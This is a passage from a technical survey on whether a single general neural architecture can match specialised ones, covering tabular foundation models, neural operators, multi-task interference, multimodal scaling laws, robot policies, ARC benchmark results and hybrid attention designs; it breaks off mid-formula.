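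Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, compared trees with neural networks on 45 datasets, mostly with about 10,000 training rows. The trees performed better even after extensive tuning of the networks. One reason is that each column of a table usually means something by itself, and a tree splits on one column at a time. When the researchers applied a random rotation, which made each new column a blend of the old ones, the networks performed better than the trees. The trees' advantage came from an inductive bias that suits tables. Goldblum's team had shown that an image network can learn from tables, but not that it can match trees.

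TabPFN has since outperformed boosted trees on small tables. Its second version, described by Hollmann, Müller and colleagues in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), is a transformer whose attention runs along both rows and columns. It trained on about 130 million artificial tables that a program generated from random chains of cause and effect. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. *TabArena* (2025), a broader comparison, found that such models do best on smaller datasets, while boosted trees remain competitive overall.

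### Physics

Physical quantities such as temperature or air speed have a value at every point in space. Most networks take values only on a fixed grid of points, and an architecture that learns on one grid may fail on a finer one. Neural operators avoid this by learning a rule that turns one whole function into another. *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (Das, 2026) describes this rule as a mapping between infinite-dimensional spaces of functions.

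The best-known version is the Fourier neural operator, which Anandkumar and her colleagues introduced in 2020. Each layer computes

v′(x) = σ( W v(x) + F⁻¹(R · F v)(x) )

Here v is the current function and x is a point in space. F breaks v into waves of different frequencies, R multiplies the lower-frequency waves by learned weights and discards the rest, and F⁻¹ turns the result back into a function of space. W is a learned matrix applied at each point, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Because the learned weights apply to waves rather than grid points, the same network can run on a coarse or a fine grid. The design assumes that broad, smooth patterns carry most of the information, which is reasonable for the flow of air and much less so for text.

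Hindustan Times' *Caltech’s Anima Anandkumar says speed just part of AI’s story in science* (2026) describes the Fourier neural operator as the foundation of Nvidia's Earth-2 weather models. Business Standard's *AI founders who walked away from Bezos' Prometheus to model the universe* reports on Anandkumar's company, Accelerated Understanding, which abandoned the transformer for a more general neural operator. The company says its model took in 5 trillion pieces of data at once in tests and could serve chip design, robotics and weather, but no independent test has backed these claims so far.

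In a direct comparison on weather forecasting, however, a general design adapted to the task did better than one made for physics. FourCastNet, an early Nvidia model that used a form of Fourier neural operator, had an error of 462.5 on the five-day forecast, compared with 296.7 for Pangu-Weather, which used attention. The two models also differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that attention is better. In the earlier test on forces among atoms, the design made for physics did better.

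### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods able to use growing computing power ultimately beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers built their own understanding into programs, which helped for a while, until larger-scale search or learning overtook them. Sutton counted convolutional networks among the winners, so his claim allows for some built-in structure. He was comparing methods and did not claim that one architecture would win everywhere.

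Board games fit the claim well. AlphaZero beat programs that experts had refined for decades, and Stockfish then replaced its hand-written rules for judging positions with a neural network, partly in 2020 and completely in 2024. Stockfish still uses a search built for chess, though, so the general method replaced only the part where it worked best. Translation, speech and images also fit. The two versions of AlphaFold partly fit, since the later one has less geometry built in but still depends on knowledge about proteins.

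Long-range forecasting, genomics and much of physics do not fit yet, and the usual explanation is that these fields have too little data. The evidence for this is mixed. If scarce data were the main obstacle, foundation models should gain a clear lead when each task has few examples, because they have already learned from other data. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving every model only 20 per cent of the task data. Only one foundation model then beat the simple baseline in satellite imaging, one in time series and two in genomics. Satellite images are also plentiful, and one of the foundation models had trained on 70 million of them. The problem there seems to be that pretraining taught the models little that the tasks required.

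Tables are the clearest case against the explanation, because the general method overtook the specialists first on the smallest datasets. TabPFN made up for the lack of real data by training on artificial tables, which gave it the bias that tables need. This works only where someone can write a program that generates realistic examples. Physicists can do this with simulators, but nobody can yet do it convincingly for share prices. The method also depends on training the network on millions of tables before it is given a new one, so TabPFN is not a design trained afresh for each task.

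## One trained network for many kinds of task

When one set of weights serves many tasks, every training step on one task also changes how the network performs the others. The shared network may do better or worse on a task than a network trained on that task alone.

### Transfer and interference

To measure the effect, researchers train one network on all the tasks and compare it with separate networks of the same design. The comparison is fair only if the joint network gets as much compute as the separate ones get between them. For task t,

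T_t = S_t(joint) − S_t(alone)

Here S_t(alone) is the score on task t of a network trained only on that task, with that task's compute budget. S_t(joint) is the score on the same task of a network trained on all the tasks, with their combined budget. A positive T_t is transfer and a negative one is interference. Someone who needs only task t would make a stricter comparison, between the joint network and one trained only on t with the combined budget. The joint network can score lower in that comparison even when T_t is positive.

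Interference arises when two tasks pull the same weights in different directions. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If g_A and g_B are the gradients for tasks A and B, a small step of size η on task A changes B's loss by about

ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. If the result is positive, practice on A also improves B. If it is negative, B gets worse.

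In a network with two weights, the gradient of task A's loss, g_A, might be (3, 1) and the gradient of task B's loss, g_B, might be (−2, 1). Their dot product is −5. With a learning rate η of 0.01, a training step on A alone lowers A's loss by about 0.1 and raises B's by about 0.05. A step on both tasks uses the sum of the gradients, (1, 2), which lowers A's loss by about 0.05 and leaves B's roughly unchanged.

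*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed removing from each task's gradient the part that opposes the other task's gradient. In the example, the combined step then lowers A's loss by 0.05 and B's by 0.025. Two years later, Kurin and colleagues found that adding up the losses usually worked as well if the rest of the training was sound. A larger network can also ease the conflict by using different weights for different tasks. Agarwala and colleagues' theorem that unrelated tasks need not block one another applies to very wide networks.

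### MultiModel

Google's 2017 network, MultiModel, learned eight tasks at once. It transcribed speech, classified photographs, wrote captions, parsed the grammar of English sentences, and translated English to and from German and French.

*One Model To Learn Them All* describes a network in which four small "modality nets" convert text, images, sound and categories to or from a common form. A shared body between them does most of the computation. It combines convolution, which came from vision research, with attention and mixture-of-experts layers, which came from language research. A command token such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree" specifies what the network should produce.

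The team then trained the same design on single tasks for a similar number of steps. The scores are the percentage of output tokens that were correct or, for ImageNet, the percentage of photographs classified correctly.

| Task | Trained on all eight | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 66 | 67 |
| English to German | 72 | 71 |
| Speech | 41 | 23 |
| Parsing | 98 | 97 |

Performance hardly changed on the tasks with plenty of data, but it improved a great deal on speech, which had little. The improvement in parsing is larger than it appears in the table, because one wrong token makes the whole sentence wrong. The network got 11.7 per cent of sentences entirely right when trained on parsing alone, 12.7 per cent when also trained on ImageNet, and 14.5 per cent when trained on all eight tasks.

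The translation data contain a lot of text, which could explain most of the improvement in parsing. The gain from ImageNet is harder to explain, since photographs contain no grammar. The team doubted that ImageNet had merely reduced overfitting, because the model was already trained with two standard methods for preventing it. They suggested that very different tasks share some basic computations, but a gain of one percentage point is weak evidence for that.

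The joint network was also larger, with 240 experts to choose from in each mixture-of-experts layer, compared with 60 in the single-task networks. Some of the improvement in speech may have come from this extra capacity.

In another test, the team removed parts of the body. Removing attention lowered accuracy on English-to-French translation from 76 to 72 per cent and left ImageNet accuracy at 67 per cent. Removing the experts instead lowered translation accuracy to 74 per cent and ImageNet accuracy to 66 per cent. So the parts borrowed from language research did not harm image classification, and one body could hold components from several fields.

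MultiModel was far behind the specialists. The right label was among its top five predictions for 86 per cent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 95 per cent for the best system. Its BLEU score for translating English to French was 30.5, compared with 40.5 for the best system. The team had done little tuning and expected the gap to shrink. But versions of MultiModel trained on a single task did no better on the large tasks, so the experiment couldn't show whether interference would appear in a network good enough to rival the specialists.

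### Gato

Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion weights, extended the approach to physical action. Reed and colleagues trained it on 604 tasks, 596 of which involved controlling something, such as a game character or a robot arm.

Gato represents both words and movements as numbered tokens. Text tokens have numbers from 0 to 31,999. A motor command is a decimal number, so a program scales it to between −1 and 1 if necessary, assigns it to one of 1,024 equal bins, and adds 32,000 to the bin's number. A command of 0.25 falls into bin 640 and becomes token 32,640. Button presses are already whole numbers, so they don't need binning. At each step, Gato takes the tokens for its observations as input and outputs the tokens for its next action, which the program turns back into a movement.

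Different tasks can look alike at the start, so the researchers began a quarter of Gato's training sequences with part of another recording of the same task. At test time, they began with a successful demonstration to indicate which task Gato should perform.

Gato learned the control tasks by imitation. Specialist programs first learned each simulated task by trial and error, and Gato trained on recordings of their better attempts. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the specialist scores 100, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. That is a remarkable range for one set of weights, but a strict test of generality would require scores within a few per cent of the specialist's.

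Gato reached human level on 23 of the 51 Atari games in one test, while a version trained only on Atari did so on 44. Gato's other tasks may have interfered with its learning of Atari, but too little practice could also explain the gap, since less than a tenth of its training examples came from those games. Its small size probably mattered too. The researchers kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, and of the three sizes they compared, the larger ones did better after the same amount of training.

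The team hoped that Gato would learn new tasks from a demonstration in its prompt, but it could attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few to hold an informative demonstration. The researchers instead trained it further on a few recordings. After training on ten recorded attempts at stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes, Gato matched the performance of the program that had produced the recordings.

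The team used tasks it had held back to test which earlier training was useful. Training on everything helped most with two of them, a pole to swing up and balance and an assembly task with a simulated robot arm. Training on the same family of tasks helped second most. Training only on text and pictures did not help with the pole and made the assembly results worse than starting from random weights. It did help with a task in a 3D maze, perhaps because the maze looks somewhat like a photograph. Transfer therefore depended on what the old and new tasks had in common, and training on a wide range of tasks did not guarantee it.

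### Training on text, images and sound from the start

Native multimodal training starts from random weights and uses all kinds of data together, instead of adding an image encoder to a trained language model. This makes it a cleaner test of transfer, because no earlier training on text can affect the result. Three groups ran controlled experiments of this kind in 2026 and reached different conclusions.

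In March, Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, compared a network trained on 520 billion tokens of text with networks trained on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video slightly improved predictions of ordinary web text. Adding captioned images made them slightly worse, which the researchers attributed to differences between captions and web text. On a less familiar collection of text, all the networks trained on mixed data predicted slightly worse than the one trained only on text. Text had a clearer benefit for image generation. With the amount of image data fixed, each addition of text improved the generated pictures.

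One of their experiments meets even the harsher test. They trained one network on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion of general text, video or captioned images. All the networks trained on a mixture answered picture questions better than the network trained only on such questions. Similarly, when the network had to predict what a robot would see after a given movement, training on half navigation data and half general data worked better than training on navigation data alone.

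The July study measured how much extra compute a developer who cares only about text would need if image data were added to training. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) mixed one, two or three multimodal tokens with every ten text tokens. Networks trained on these mixtures needed about 4.7, 9.8 and 16.9 per cent more compute, respectively, to predict text as well as a text-only network.

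If the multimodal data had not helped with text, the increases would have been 10, 20 and 30 per cent, because the network would have needed as much text training as before, plus training on the other tokens. The actual increases were smaller, so the multimodal data replaced some of the text training. A joint network still needed more training than a text-only network, but less than a text network and a separate image network combined. These figures come from fitted curves, and reaching them may require a network of a different size.

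The least favourable result came in October. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained 268 mixture-of-experts networks with up to 8.3 billion weights on text, images and sound. They fitted a scaling law in which other modalities change how much a modality's own data is worth. Leaving out repeated data, it is

D_eff = D × e^(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)

D is the number of tokens in the modality of interest, and D_eff is their effective number. The other two modalities make up shares h₁ and h₂ of the mixture. Each v measures how much the corresponding modality helps (if positive) or harms (if negative).

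| Source of the effect | On text | On images | On sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.583 | −0.102 |
| Images | −0.558 | – | −0.795 |
| Sound | 0.146 | 0.130 | – |

Adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the value of about 50 billion of the text tokens. Images harm sound the most. The researchers treated sound as neutral because the small benefits they found from it changed too much when they left out some of the runs.

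The modalities also compete for the network's weights. According to the fitted law, when text makes up a tenth of the training data, the network predicts text as if it had 66 per cent of its actual weights. The figure is 47 per cent for images and 19 per cent for sound.

Repeating scarce data cannot make up for much of this. However often the network sees the same images, they are never worth more than about two passes over fresh data, and the limit for sound is about 2.8 passes. The law predicted the losses of three further runs, one of them with a larger network of 12.6 billion weights, and eight of the nine predictions were within 2.6 per cent. The exception was the text loss of a language model given further training on mostly images and sound, where the loss jumped and did not settle.

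### Why the three studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from treating image understanding and image generation as one task. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the two separately, text helped the network understand images (coefficient +0.400) but interfered with generating them (−0.716). Their results on understanding therefore agree with those of Tong and colleagues.

The results still conflict on generating images, and they also conflict on text. Khandelwal's group found that adding images to the training data harms performance on text even when the amount of text stays the same, whereas the other two groups found almost no effect or a slight benefit. A likely reason is that the networks differed in how much the modalities had to share. In the experiments on mixing data, Tong's network had separate feed-forward layers for text and images, which had worked better than a shared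 one. Khandelwal's networks used the same experts for text, images and sound, and these experts did not specialise by modality as those in Tong's mixture-of-experts network did.

The networks also produced images differently. Tong's group used flow matching, while Khandelwal's networks predicted image tokens one after another, as they did words. Khandelwal and colleagues warn that their coefficients probably depend on the tokenisers and the loss. If so, interference depends partly on design, and a better architecture could reduce it. Confirming this would take an experiment that changes one of these choices at a time.

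The studies also differ on how to divide a growing budget between more weights and more data. The best number of weights grows as C^a, where C is the compute. Khandelwal and colleagues put a at 0.50 for text and images and 0.62 for sound. At those values, 100 times the compute would make the best network 10 times as large for text and images and about 17 times as large for sound. Wu and colleagues found about 0.65 for text, while Tong and colleagues concluded that images need relatively more data than text. A single network has only one size, so it may be too large for one modality and too small for another. Mixtures of experts reduce this problem, since each token uses only some of the weights.

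### One robot policy for a hundred tasks

Robots are a harder case because a small error in one movement can spoil everything that follows. A policy is a network that chooses a robot's actions, and a generalist policy does so for many tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a generalist policy that a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built for 100 simulated household tasks, such as cooking hot dogs or installing a modem. The group trained it on 20,000 human demonstrations totaling about 1,950 hours.

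The group compared this policy with a bank of policies of the same design, each trained on a subset of the tasks. The group chose one policy from the bank for each task, based on earlier tests. Each approach had ten attempts at each task.

| | One policy for all 100 tasks | Bank of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that completed the task | 27.2% | 40.6% |
| Average share of a task's goals met | 46.0% | 60.4% |
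| Tasks completed at least once | 70 | 80 |

The robot had a third fewer successes with one shared set of weights than with the bank of specialised networks, but this comparison can't be used to measure interference between tasks. The researchers caution that specialisation was only one of the differences. They also picked the best saved version of a network for each task and adjusted how the robot carried out its commands. The bank had more weights in total, and the shared network and the bank did not have equal compute.

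The same group also found that broad training can help. On 12 selected tasks, a policy that began with weights trained on all 100 tasks completed 39.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 20.8 per cent for one that began with a network trained only to predict robot actions as tokens. The 100 tasks included the 12, so some of the gain may come from extra practice on them. In one simulated run, the robot dropped a boxing glove while carrying it to the washing machine, then picked it up and finished the job, although no demonstration of that task included such a recovery. The researchers think the robot reused a skill from other tasks but cannot tell which tasks.

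They suggest a compromise in which all tasks share the parts of the network that interpret what the robot sees, and smaller specialised parts produce the movements. A learned router would choose among the specialised parts. They haven't yet tested this design in a comparison with equal compute and equal numbers of weights.

### Learning a new task from the prompt

In-context learning is when a network learns a new task without any change to its weights. A user puts a few examples in the prompt, and the network continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made this widely known with GPT-3. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly 76.9 per cent of the time when given only an instruction, and 100 per cent of the time when the prompt included worked examples.

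GPT-3 had seen addition in training, so the examples may only have shown it what the user wanted. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) by giving language models examples with random labels. Accuracy barely fell on many classification tasks. The models seemed to use the examples mainly to recognise the kind of text and the possible answers, which they could do without learning anything new.

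A model can sometimes learn more than that from a prompt. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Later work found that most of the benefit came from the translated sentences and little from the explanations of grammar.

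Attention is one way a network could learn from examples while its weights stay fixed. If the keys are the inputs of the examples and the values are their answers, an attention layer returns an average of the answers, weighted by how similar each example is to the new case. This is a simple statistical method of prediction, and further layers can refine the result.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, worked this out for reinforcement learning. Their network estimates the value of a situation, meaning the total reward that a robot can expect from there on if it keeps to a given policy. The prompt contains a record of situations and rewards. Each layer makes one correction:

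V_new(s) = V(s) + α × the sum of b_j κ(s_j, s) over the recorded situations s_j

V(s) is the current estimate for situation s, and α sets the size of the correction. κ(s_j, s) measures how similar situation s_j is to s. The error b_j is the reward received at s_j, plus the discounted estimate for the next situation, minus the estimate for s_j. If situations like s turned out better than expected, the estimate for s goes up.

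He and colleagues proved that one fixed set of weights can carry out these steps for any record from any task. They then applied a single set of weights to several simulated robot tasks, including placing objects on a shelf and pressing a button, and the errors shrank as the theory predicts.

The proof also shows the method's limits. All the tasks have to suit the same measure of similarity, so a network trained on one task can fail on another that needs a different measure. The method works less well where values change suddenly between neighbouring situations, and it adds a constant error to every estimate. Most importantly, the network only evaluates a policy it is given, so a robot would still need a way to find a better one.

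### Reusing a language model on other data

A trained network can also be adapted to new tasks that use a different kind of data. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Grover and colleagues froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, a language model. They trained only the input and output layers and a few other weights, about 0.1 per cent of the total. The tasks included classifying images, evaluating nested lists of operations and sorting proteins into families. The mostly frozen network performed about as well as a transformer fully trained on each task, and better than one whose frozen layers had random weights. Lu and colleagues concluded that training on language had produced computations useful for other kinds of data.

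Later that year, Rothermel, Li and colleagues checked the result in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*. They found that the frozen network had appeared to succeed only because the learning rates were poorly chosen. With properly tuned rates, a network trained from scratch beat it. But when they let every weight change, starting from the language-trained network matched or beat starting from random weights on all their tasks. The language model was therefore a useful starting point for other kinds of data, but engineers still had to retrain its layers.

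In 2026, Wu and colleagues found that native multimodal training improved their networks' spatial reasoning on problems posed entirely in words, a more direct form of transfer between kinds of data. The networks could also learn picture tasks from examples in the prompt. The prompt held only about 4,000 tokens, so the researchers shrank each image to at most 512 tokens to fit the examples in.

General-purpose models can now control robots without training for the specific task. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* cites an evaluation on 42 robot tasks in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, ranked above all 40 public robot policies in the comparison. The model still had difficulty with precise and fast-changing movements.

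## Whether the transformer is already the general architecture

If the transformer is already a general architecture, the search for one ended in 2017, and most of the remaining work is to improve training. Engineers have used the same basic design for text, pictures, sound and robot movements. It has kept improving as they trained it with more compute, and it has passed tests that seemed to require new ideas. Critics point to things that transformers still do badly. Each weakness could come from the architecture, the training method or the data, and a new architecture is the obvious remedy only if the current one is the cause.

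### Tests that seemed to need new ideas

The best known of these tests is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so memorising old ones should not help. In the first public contest in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations.

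According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models kept improving on other benchmarks from 2019 to 2024 as developers added data and compute, with no further changes in architecture, but they still did badly on ARC. Scores rose only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Foundation credits the rise to this reasoning at the time of the test, which is a change in how developers train and run a model. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 96.0 per cent on the original test and 84.6 per cent on a harder second version, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

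The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the puzzles with small computer games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The Foundation kept only games that at least two out of ten members of the public could finish the first time they saw them. A player's score for a level is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions that a typical successful person needs and a is the number that the player used. There is a cap for players who need fewer actions than the person. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1 per cent, so blind trial and error earns almost nothing.

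When the games came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, as revised in April. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions. ARC Prize acknowledges in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. In a second set of runs, under conditions that suited it better, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels.

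ARC Prize does not take this as proof of human-level generality. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Still, any argument made in March that current methods could not learn an unfamiliar game efficiently was disproved within six months.

### What else could explain the scores

The architecture's share of the credit is much harder to determine. Part of the gain came from the harness, the program that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly tripled.

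| Model | Date | Games | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Hidden | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Public | Reasoning kept, old messages summarised | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Hidden | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Hidden | Reasoning kept, old messages summarised | 99.9% |

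The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and OpenAI ran the July test on its own model. But ARC Prize measured the rise from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at full effort. The architecture and weights were the same in both.

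Training data is another possible explanation. While solving ARC puzzles, Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for the colours, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The Foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the correct ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* raises the possibility that most of the gains on the first two versions came from this kind of practice. For the third version, the Foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, which makes practice less useful but doesn't rule it out.

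OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-6 Astra. The "T" in GPT stands for transformer, but outsiders can't check how much of the 2017 transformer design Astra keeps. Marcus (2026) called the system a genuine advance in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but complained that scientists know little about how it works. Companies that do release their models' weights, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, regularly announce architectural changes, but their reports rarely document which ideas failed and why, according to *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

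This secrecy weakens both sides of the argument, because nobody can show whether a plain transformer learned the games or a new architecture was needed.

### The cost of attention

The computation attention requires grows with the square of the input's length. This is a flaw in the architecture itself, and engineers have done more to fix it than any other flaw.

The usual repair is a hybrid, which replaces most of the attention layers with layers that have a fixed-size memory. One such layer, called Gated DeltaNet, stores what it has read in a table of numbers, S, and updates the table after each token:

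S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

k_t and v_t are the token's key and value, as in attention, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. α_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, and β_t sets how strongly the new value replaces the one stored under the same key. To read the memory, the layer multiplies S_t by the token's query.

Suppose the memory returns 5 for a key of length 1, and a new token pairs that key with the value 9. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the memory then returns 7. If β is 1, it returns 9 because the new value has completely replaced the old one. The update takes the same amount of computation for the millionth token as for the tenth, so total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

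However, a fixed-size memory can fill up. A memory of b bits has at most 2^b possible states. There are more possible texts of b + 1 bits than that, so some of them must leave the memory in the same state, and the network cannot then repeat them all correctly. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) proved a result of this kind and found that transformers also learned to copy strings with much less training than fixed-memory networks. A transformer avoids the problem by keeping the key and value of every token, but the memory and computation it needs for each new token therefore grow with the length of the text.

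Hybrids therefore keep a few attention layers for exact recall. Wang and colleagues call hybrids a mainstream choice and describe two. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention. OLMo 3, an open American model, repeats a pattern of three layers in which each token attends only to nearby earlier tokens, followed by one layer of full attention.

In both designs, the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the text's length. In a network of 48 layers reading 100,000 tokens, full attention in every layer needs 480 billion comparisons. Full attention in every fourth layer needs 120 billion, plus much less computation in the other layers. Doubling the length of the text still quadruples the 120 billion. At any given length, using full attention in only every fourth layer reduces this part of the computation by at most a factor of four.

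In August 2026, Alibaba released a model that goes further, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to preview the architecture planned for its Qwen4 family. It combines Gated DeltaNet with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, reports that it uses 6 billion of its 125 billion weights for each token. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a Korean summary of Alibaba's technical report, compares it with an earlier flagship, Qwen3.7-Plus, which uses 17 billion per token. Before any fine-tuning, the new model was ahead on 8 of 14 benchmarks and at most 2.6 points behind on the rest, with about a ninth of the training compute.

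Alibaba changed several things at once, so the ninefold saving cannot be attributed to architecture alone. It made two architectural changes, widening the paths that carry information between layers and adding learned vectors for short runs of tokens. It also switched to a different training algorithm, Muon, and trained the model on a third as many tokens. The summary does not separate the effect of better data from that of a better design.

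If an architecture is the fixed plan of operations and connections, a hybrid is a new architecture, but so is every transformer with a different arrangement of layers. By that standard, people find new architectures every month. A more useful standard is whether the network can learn some kind of task that a transformer of similar size cannot. Hybrids have not shown this ability. They cut text into tokens as transformers do, pass them through the same kind of stack and keep the feed-forward layers. Their memory layers revive an older idea, recurrence, to process long inputs more efficiently. A forecaster who counts hybrids would therefore say that researchers have already found a successor to the transformer, but one who requires a new ability would say they are still looking.

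Heavy computing requirements can limit a network's abilities when they stop it from reading a whole book or a year of records. Software can sometimes work around this, as the summaries in OpenAI's harness did, but a summary loses details, and the model has to choose which to keep before it is clear which will matter.

### Weights that stop changing

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can use what is in its prompt, but it retains nothing after the conversation ends. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists this lack of lasting memory among LeCun's reasons for thinking language models will not reach human-level intelligence. Zuzanna Stamirowska runs Pathway, a company that builds alternatives to the transformer. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, an interview with Lorica (2026), she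 called transformers "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience".

The architecture doesn't prevent further learning, however. Laboratories freeze the weights because updating a separate copy for each user would be expensive, and because a model that keeps changing is hard to test for safety. In the 2024 ARC contest, some of the best entries changed the weights during the test, by briefly training a language model on each new puzzle's examples before generating an answer. With this technique, called test-time training, a transformer scored 53.5 per cent on hidden puzzles from the first version of ARC. A year later, a team from Nvidia won with 24 per cent on the second version, using a transformer with only 4 billion weights.

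A harder problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. It is a form of interference, made worse because the network no longer trains on the old task's data, which would correct changes that harm the old skill. Convolutional and recurrent networks also forget this way, so the transformer cannot be the whole cause. Mixing in some old data helps, which suggests that much of the problem comes from how the network is trained.

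Researchers at Google have nonetheless tried to deal with it through design. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues describe a transformer as a system with only two speeds. What attention holds in memory changes with every token, while the feed-forward weights never change after training. They propose a range of speeds in between. A feed-forward layer with an interval of C tokens would change its weights only once per interval:

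W_new = W − η × (the sum of the gradients over the last C tokens)

Layers with a short interval would adapt to the current page, and layers with a long one would change slowly and so keep older knowledge.

At its largest size, 1.3 billion weights, the test network Hope averaged about 57 per cent on a set of common-sense and language tests, compared with about 52 for a transformer trained on the same amount of text. But an earlier Google design, Titans, had already scored within half a point of Hope. The tests show that a network with several speeds can be a good language model, but they don't measure whether it could work at a job for a year and remember what it learned in the first month.

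Letting the model write notes is a remedy that takes less computation. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra kept notes in its own shorthand. One recorded the level, the position of a rotating hub and the lengths of several moving parts. With these notes, a network with fixed weights could learn the rules of a game and use them many moves later. Notes work well for facts and plans, but it is less clear that they can replace practice. A person who has learned to type, for example, does not consult notes about where the keys are. The games are too short to test whether notes can replace this kind of practice.

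### Learning from less data

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, compares a teenage driver with Waymo's self-driving system to explain why some researchers want a different kind of system. A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, and its cars still occasionally drive in circles.

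The comparison is not quite fair, because the teenager starts with an evolved brain and sixteen years of experience. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told the publication Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, rather than at learning in general. For example, we wouldn't expect a teenager to learn to predict protein structures in 50 hours.

There is also some evidence that training is part of the problem. In the 2023 BabyLM competition, entrants could train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. The winning model, a modified transformer, did better on the competition's language tests than models trained on trillions of words. Those tests cover only grammar and simple understanding, and no model trained on so little text can write software. But this result suggests that the transformer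 architecture does not require trillions of words to learn grammar.

Very small networks offer another answer to the data problem on ARC. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports competitive results from networks with only 7 million weights and no pretraining. One of the first such networks, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had 27 million weights. It passes information repeatedly between a fast part and a slow part, a design its inventors based on the brain. When the ARC Prize team tested its components in 2025, a transformer of similar size did almost as well. Most of the benefit came from the training method, which fed each answer back into the network for improvement and used many altered copies of the example grids.

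These small networks train on the examples from the very puzzles on which they will be tested. Pathway's BDH-CQ does not. In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) describe a network of 150 million weights that learns a new puzzle only from the examples put in front of it. It first reads the examples one at a time and updates a memory, S:

S_t = U(S_(t−1), D_t)

where D_t is the t-th example and U is part of the trained network. It then works on the new grid in a separate workspace, H, which it revises again and again:

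H_(r+1) = F(H_r, S_K)

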